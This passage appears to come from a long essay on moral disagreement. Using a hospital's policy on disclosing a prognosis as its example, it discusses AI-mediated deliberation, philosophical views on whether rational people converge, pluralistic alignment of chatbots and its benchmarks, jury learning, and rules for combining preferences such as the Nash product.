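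*Beyond argumentation* tested similar conversations about policies on which Americans disagree, in two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In one, a chatbot asked people for arguments supporting their position on gun regulation based on mental health. Those with extreme positions became significantly more moderate than people who instead wrote down their reflections, used an AI system to regulate their emotions, or had AI correct their grammar.

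Writing alone probably does not explain the effect, since one of the comparison groups also wrote about the issue. Participants also had no group to conform to, though some may have guessed the purpose of the chatbot's questions. The result leaves open whether participants changed their values or just became less sure that the policy would work.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments with AI-assisted deliberation used a chatbot to mediate between people. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their work on the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who developed an influential theory of deliberation. It works in several steps:

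1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their comments to write a new set of drafts and choose again.

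The method combines the two approaches to disagreement. Members give reasons in their own words, but the system chooses a statement by aggregating their preferences, most of which it predicts. Members do not argue with each other directly. Ben could write that the old man had asked for his daughters to deal with the doctors, but Anna would learn this only if the group's statement included it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the over 5,700 participants in the evaluations often preferred the AI system's statements to those written by human mediators, and that groups were less polarised afterwards.

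These two results measure different things. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues of the first that high ratings show only that a language model can find wording people like. On this view, deliberation succeeds if it improves people's understanding, which their satisfaction with a statement does not measure. For example, all hundred of the hospital's respondents might give a high rating to "Doctors should be honest and compassionate, and should involve families where appropriate," but they would still disagree about whom to tell first.

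The fall in polarisation is harder to dismiss because it concerns people's own views, but it could have several causes. The statement may have contained a reason that some members had not considered. Members may also have taken it as the view of the rest of the group and moved towards it to fit in. Researchers could test this by showing the same statement to two sets of people, describing it to one as their group's shared position and to the other as a stranger's opinion. If only the first set changed their views, conformity would be the likely cause.

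*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that several other critics objected in 2025 to optimising a system for agreement. They wrote that this treats deliberation as a way to produce a result, when the legitimacy of deliberation depends on the process. This matters most when a decision binds people who disagree with it. The forty respondents who want the family told first may accept losing if the other sixty have heard and answered their reasons. A well-written statement can get high ratings from both sides without anyone having answered those reasons.

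Some projects have language models deliberate in place of citizens. *The Deliberative Deficit* argues that this does not even approximate real deliberation, because the models do not start with the different perspectives that make deliberation informative, and their opinions tend to drift towards a default view as they talk. A simulated Ben could argue for telling the family first, but it could not tell the hospital which patient the real Ben had pictured.

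## Disagreement that survives context and deliberation

Suppose two more of the hospital's respondents, Eva and Frank, read about the same patient, a seventy-year-old man with a wife and two sons. He has never said how much he wants to know, and if a doctor asked him, he would guess that he is dying. Eva and Frank accept the same evidence about how such patients fare and spend an afternoon answering each other's objections. Afterward, Eva still thinks nobody should learn that a man is dying before he does, and Frank still thinks the family should hear first and decide together how to tell him.

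A disagreement is *fundamental* if it remains when people share the facts, have the same case in mind and reason well. This is a stronger condition than persistence. The hospital can measure persistence by asking people the same question twice, but someone can repeat an answer that rests on a false belief. Eva and Frank may have overlooked a fact, as Brandt may have among the Hopi, or one of them may have reasoned badly. Whether their disagreement is fundamental therefore depends partly on what they would conclude if they reasoned perfectly.

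### Whether fully rational people would agree

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would end up agreeing. On his account, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of them would want them to do it in their circumstances. This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates without mistakes.

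Smith then considers what people mean when they argue about reasons. If Eva says doctors have a reason to tell this man first and Frank denies it, each thinks the other is wrong. Like Jane and Eric in their dispute about meat, they would have nothing to argue about if "reason" meant only "reason by my own standards". Smith concludes that their claims make sense only if fully rational versions of them would want the same thing done in this case. If those versions would want different things, there are no reasons of the kind Eva and Frank are arguing about.

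This shows what people assume when they argue about morality, but not that they would converge. Smith expects convergence because rational people, when they deliberate, look for general principles that justify their particular desires, and give up desires that don't fit. Moral arguments have produced agreement before, for instance about slavery, and Smith thinks people in entrenched disputes have often deferred to an authority instead of reflecting.

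But the dispute over slavery ended, partly through laws and wars, so we can learn little from it about the disputes that remain. People who look for principles may also arrive at different ones. Eva could build a consistent set around the individual, while Frank could build one around the family.

Sharon Street defends this possibility in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with, so coherent people could have very different reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* places her among philosophers who develop such views from Hume's work. One of her examples is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and whose values are consistent. Street accepts that he would have no reason to stop, although everyone else would have good reason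 to stop him.

Her title refers to an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. In one version, his indifference ends when Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog reply to Street, recounts her point that he would then be at war with himself, since he would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday and regret it when the day came. So some strange values may contain a conflict that better reasoning would remove.

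But Caligula's values need not contain such a conflict, and the same is true of Eva's and Frank's. Smith could say that Caligula is not fully rational, but he would have to identify the mistake. Saying that Caligula values the wrong things would assume what Smith is trying to prove. Street seems to have the better argument, because Smith needs fully rational people to end up with the same values from every coherent starting point, and we can't check this without fully rational people to observe.

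### Disagreement between reasonable people

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described the "burdens of judgement", the ordinary difficulties that lead real people to different conclusions even when they are careful and fair-minded. Most of them affect Eva and Frank. The evidence about how patients fare is complicated. Both care about candour and protection but weigh them differently. Words such as "harm" are vague, and it is unclear whether a week of not knowing counts. Their different life experiences affect how they judge the evidence and the values. No policy can satisfy every value, so any choice will sacrifice something important.

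None of this implies that either of them is selfish, prejudiced or stupid. Rawls thought that people living under free institutions would always disagree in this way. His view is compatible with Smith's, because real people fall short of full rationality. Under Rawls's view, Eva can still think Frank is wrong, as long as she accepts that a reasonable person could agree with him. But she may not use political power to impose her whole outlook on him, and on basic political questions she owes him reasons he could reasonably accept. Rawls was thinking mainly of constitutions, but a public hospital's policy also binds people who reject the outlook behind it.

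In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose that people who cannot agree on an answer look for "meta-consensus." This includes meta-agreement about how the options line up, but people can also agree that the disputed values are legitimate, the disputed beliefs are credible, and only certain options are acceptable. Eva could accept that a family's wish to protect a dying man is a legitimate reason, even though she gives it less weight than Frank does. Frank could accept that the man's claim to know first is also legitimate, even though he gives it less weight than Eva does.

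They might also agree to rule out telling nobody. In the earlier example, dropping that option changed the winner of the Borda count. Agreement on which options are acceptable can therefore improve a vote even if no one changes their mind about the remaining ones. Eva and Frank would still have to choose among those, and someone who considers any delay in telling the patient a form of lying may be unable to agree on which options are acceptable.

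### Three ways for a chatbot to represent disagreement

The hospital needs one policy, but a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for AI systems. One of these, Overton pluralism, is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable.

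| Form | What the chatbot does | Its answer to the prognosis question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Gives the case for telling the patient, for asking him and for speaking to the family first |
| Steerable | Adopts a chosen perspective | Recommends speaking to the family first if the user asks for advice based on Frank's values |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a particular population does | Says "tell the patient" in 60% of conversations and "family first" in 40% |

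These forms of pluralism suit different purposes. A daughter wondering what to do may want to see the range of answers, while a hospital that has adopted a policy will want a chatbot that follows it. Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how people will answer a survey, but it would give the daughter an answer picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable when a system's behaviour needs tight control.

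Each form also requires someone to make a choice. In Overton pluralism, the choice is which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. In steerable pluralism, the choice is which perspectives to allow, and broad ones can lead to stereotypes. A chatbot told to answer "as a Korean American" might always advise hiding a cancer diagnosis from the patient, although 47% of the Korean Americans in Blackhall's survey wanted the patient to know.

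Under distributional pluralism, somebody has to choose the population, and a model can match that population overall while being wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that swaps the opinions of two equally large groups. Suppose half the hospital's respondents are nurses, 90% of whom choose telling the patient, and half are patients' relatives, 30% of whom do, for an overall figure of 60%. A chatbot that predicts 30% for nurses and 90% for relatives also gets 60% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

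### How well chatbots have done

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of Overton pluralism. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each person three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well replies from eight chatbots represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the group that held it gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

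The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. Among participants, 61% supported stricter laws and 5% held a mixed position. A reply that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the viewpoints by how many people hold them would raise the score to about 0.66.

Each of the eight chatbots covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average, and all eight combined covered only 69%. With weighting, the average score was 0.48. A reply that represented only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

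These scores may understate how well the chatbots represented people's views. Someone whose view gets one fair paragraph out of six might not say that the reply "mostly" represents it, so a reply that treated all six views well could still score poorly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the rankings were stable when they varied the threshold of 4, but a lower threshold would presumably raise the scores. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

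The researchers also found that people in another study tended to see chatbots that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. A bland reply can look neutral because it leaves out minority views. But this comparison covered only seven chatbots and 15 questions, and a correlation of −0.41 among so few chatbots could easily be due to chance.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared chatbots' replies with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the replies covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed a belief. So if Frank mentioned his view first, he would see less of the case against it.

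Developers can train a model directly for coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system combined the answers of several models representing different communities. But a chatbot can raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring what share of the views in a reply have real supporters.

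A reply that changes when the user names a perspective may only caricature it, so the change isn't enough for steerable pluralism. Matching someone's decisions isn't always enough either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organisation's values when making decisions for it. In one area, models with similarly accurate decisions differed widely in how well their decision process matched those values. A chatbot could likewise reproduce the hospital's past decisions about elderly patients by relying on their age, and then give the wrong advice about an old man who asks for the truth.

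Some tests reward the opposite of steerability. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asked models to explain why they believed one side of a controversy, and then why they believed the other. A model scored well if it kept the same view both times or refused both requests. Scores ranged from 7 to 69 out of 100. A steerable chatbot should argue Eva's side for Eva and Frank's side for Frank, but it would do badly on this test if it did.

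Sorensen reports that instruction tuning makes models worse at distributional pluralism and at adapting to individuals. Sorensen's alternative often improved distributional pluralism, including on datasets not used in training.

### Choosing a jury

In the work just described, researchers usually decide whose views to represent. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, lets whoever uses the system decide. They designed the method for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where a standard system follows the majority of its annotators.

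The system first trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge a comment. The user then decides the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women. The system picks annotators who fit the seats, predicts their judgements and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup, so the result doesn't depend on which annotators it picked. When practitioners chose their own juries, the verdicts differed from a standard system's in 14% of cases.

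The mix of jurors can decide the outcome. Suppose three-quarters of nurses would tell the patient first in a case like Eva and Frank's, but only a quarter of bereaved relatives would. A jury of eight nurses and four relatives would on average favour telling him first by 7 to 5. With four nurses and eight relatives, it would favour the family by 7 to 5. Jury learning doesn't show which jury is right, but it makes the user choose one openly, whereas majority labels leave the choice to whoever recruited the annotators.

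The method depends on predicting individuals' judgements well, and these predictions have improved. In a 2025 contest on learning from disagreement, a system by Sorensen came first both in predicting individuals' judgements and in predicting how a group's judgements were spread. But the jurors never meet, so a model that predicts Ben's verdict from his past answers will also reproduce his assumption that the daughters deal with the doctors. Some rule is also still needed to combine the jurors' verdicts into one.

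### When one decision binds everyone

A chatbot can show users several answers, but the hospital has to decide whether its doctors speak to the 70-year-old man first. The hospital could take a vote or choose the policy with the greatest total benefit. It could also use the *Nash product*, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. This rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining.

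Suppose everyone rates each policy from 1 to 10, with identical ratings within the group of sixty respondents who favour telling and within the group of forty who favour the family. The last column shows the hundredth root of the product of all 100 ratings, which keeps the numbers small.

| Policy | Rating by each of the 60 | Rating by each of the 40 | First-choice votes | Average | Nash product |
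| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the patient | 5 | 1 | 60 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Ask the patient | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Family first | 1 | 10 | 40 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Each rule picks a different policy. Telling the patient wins the vote. Speaking to the family first has the highest total, because the forty care so much. Asking has the highest Nash product, because a very low rating from either group lowers a product more than a sum. A rule associated with Rawls, which maximises the benefit of whoever gets least, would also choose asking.

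The three rules need different information. A vote needs only people's choices. Total benefit requires comparing how strongly different people feel, so if the sixty tripled all their ratings, telling the patient would win. The Nash product would still favour asking, because tripling one group's ratings raises every policy's product by the same factor. But the Nash product depends on where the scale starts. If the forty added 10 to each of their ratings, telling the patient would have the highest product. Choices don't reveal that starting point, so the hospital cannot determine from preference data alone which policy has the highest Nash product.

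Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which of these rules matches people's idea of a good compromise. They asked Americans to choose between three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
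| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | $53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | $203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | $153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest total, and it would also win a vote because groups B and C both prefer it. The third has the highest Nash product. Some participants saw charts of the proposals and others saw only the numbers. Random guessing would produce 33% in each row below.

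| Participants chose | With charts | Numbers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Nash option, when the rules disagreed | 67–76% | 54% |
| The option with the highest total, when the rules disagreed | 11–18% | 17% |
| The option both rules favoured, when they agreed | 64–76% | 42% |

People clearly preferred the Nash option, even with charts designed to make the total easy to see. Participants who saw only numbers did little better than chance at picking an option that both rules favoured (last row), which is a reason for caution about their results. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the Nash option to those chosen by Rawls's rule and by a version of total benefit that penalises inequality.

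The question's wording may have influenced the result. The researchers asked for the "best compromise", which suggests that everyone should get something. People might answer differently if asked which proposal the health department should adopt. The participants also had nothing at stake, and every proposal helped every group at least slightly, so the study doesn't show what people find fair when someone has to lose.

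Choosing the Nash product rather than total benefit as the rule changed the result in 17% of scenarios with random numbers and 15% of cases in a collection of moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of Moral Machine cases.

Either rule raises a further problem when applied to Eva and Frank. A cheaper medical visit benefits the person who pays for it, but Eva favors telling the patient because she thinks it is right, not because she expects to benefit. Scoring her conviction as a 5 treats it as part of her own welfare, and gives her less influence than someone who feels more strongly but has thought less about the question. A vote avoids this by treating her answer as an opinion about what to do. That is a good reason to vote on fundamental disagreements, preferably after people have agreed which options are acceptable.

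### Which views to leave out

Representing people's views faithfully also means representing their prejudices and mistakes. Suppose ten of the forty chose the family because they think women cannot cope with bad news and their husbands should decide for them. A chatbot that matched the population would express this view in 10% of its answers, and a jury might include people who hold it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism repeats common opinions even when they are harmful. They also warn that presenting a range of answers can make weak claims seem as strong as better ones.

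One proposal is to limit answers to reasonable ones. But it counts an answer as reasonable if many people agree with it, so a common prejudice would pass. The proposal allows further restrictions, such as safety rules, but somebody has to write them.

Defenders of faithful representation reply that deciding which views to exclude is itself a value judgement. They are right, and such judgements can look bad later. For example, a panel of the doctors in Oken's 1961 survey might have excluded "tell the patient" as cruel.

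But including every view is a value judgement too. Giving the ten respondents' view a tenth of the chatbot's answers implies that the view deserves to influence how doctors treat women. The hospital therefore has to justify its choice either way, and the reply doesn't show that it should include every view.

Some of that work is factual. The hospital can investigate whether women cope worse than men with a prognosis, and correcting a false belief about it excludes nobody's values. If some of the ten still think husbands should decide, the hospital needs a moral reason to overrule them. Rawls offers one. He holds that reasonable people propose terms that others could accept as equals, and female patients could hardly accept letting their husbands decide. Under Dryzek and Niemeyer's approach, the participants, including women, would discuss whether the view is legitimate. That makes the exclusion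 less arbitrary, although a majority could rule out a minority's value in the same way.

The hospital can also exclude a view from its policy but keep it in its records. If it deleted the ten answers, it would no longer know that a tenth of its respondents thought this way about women, or that there was a belief to correct.
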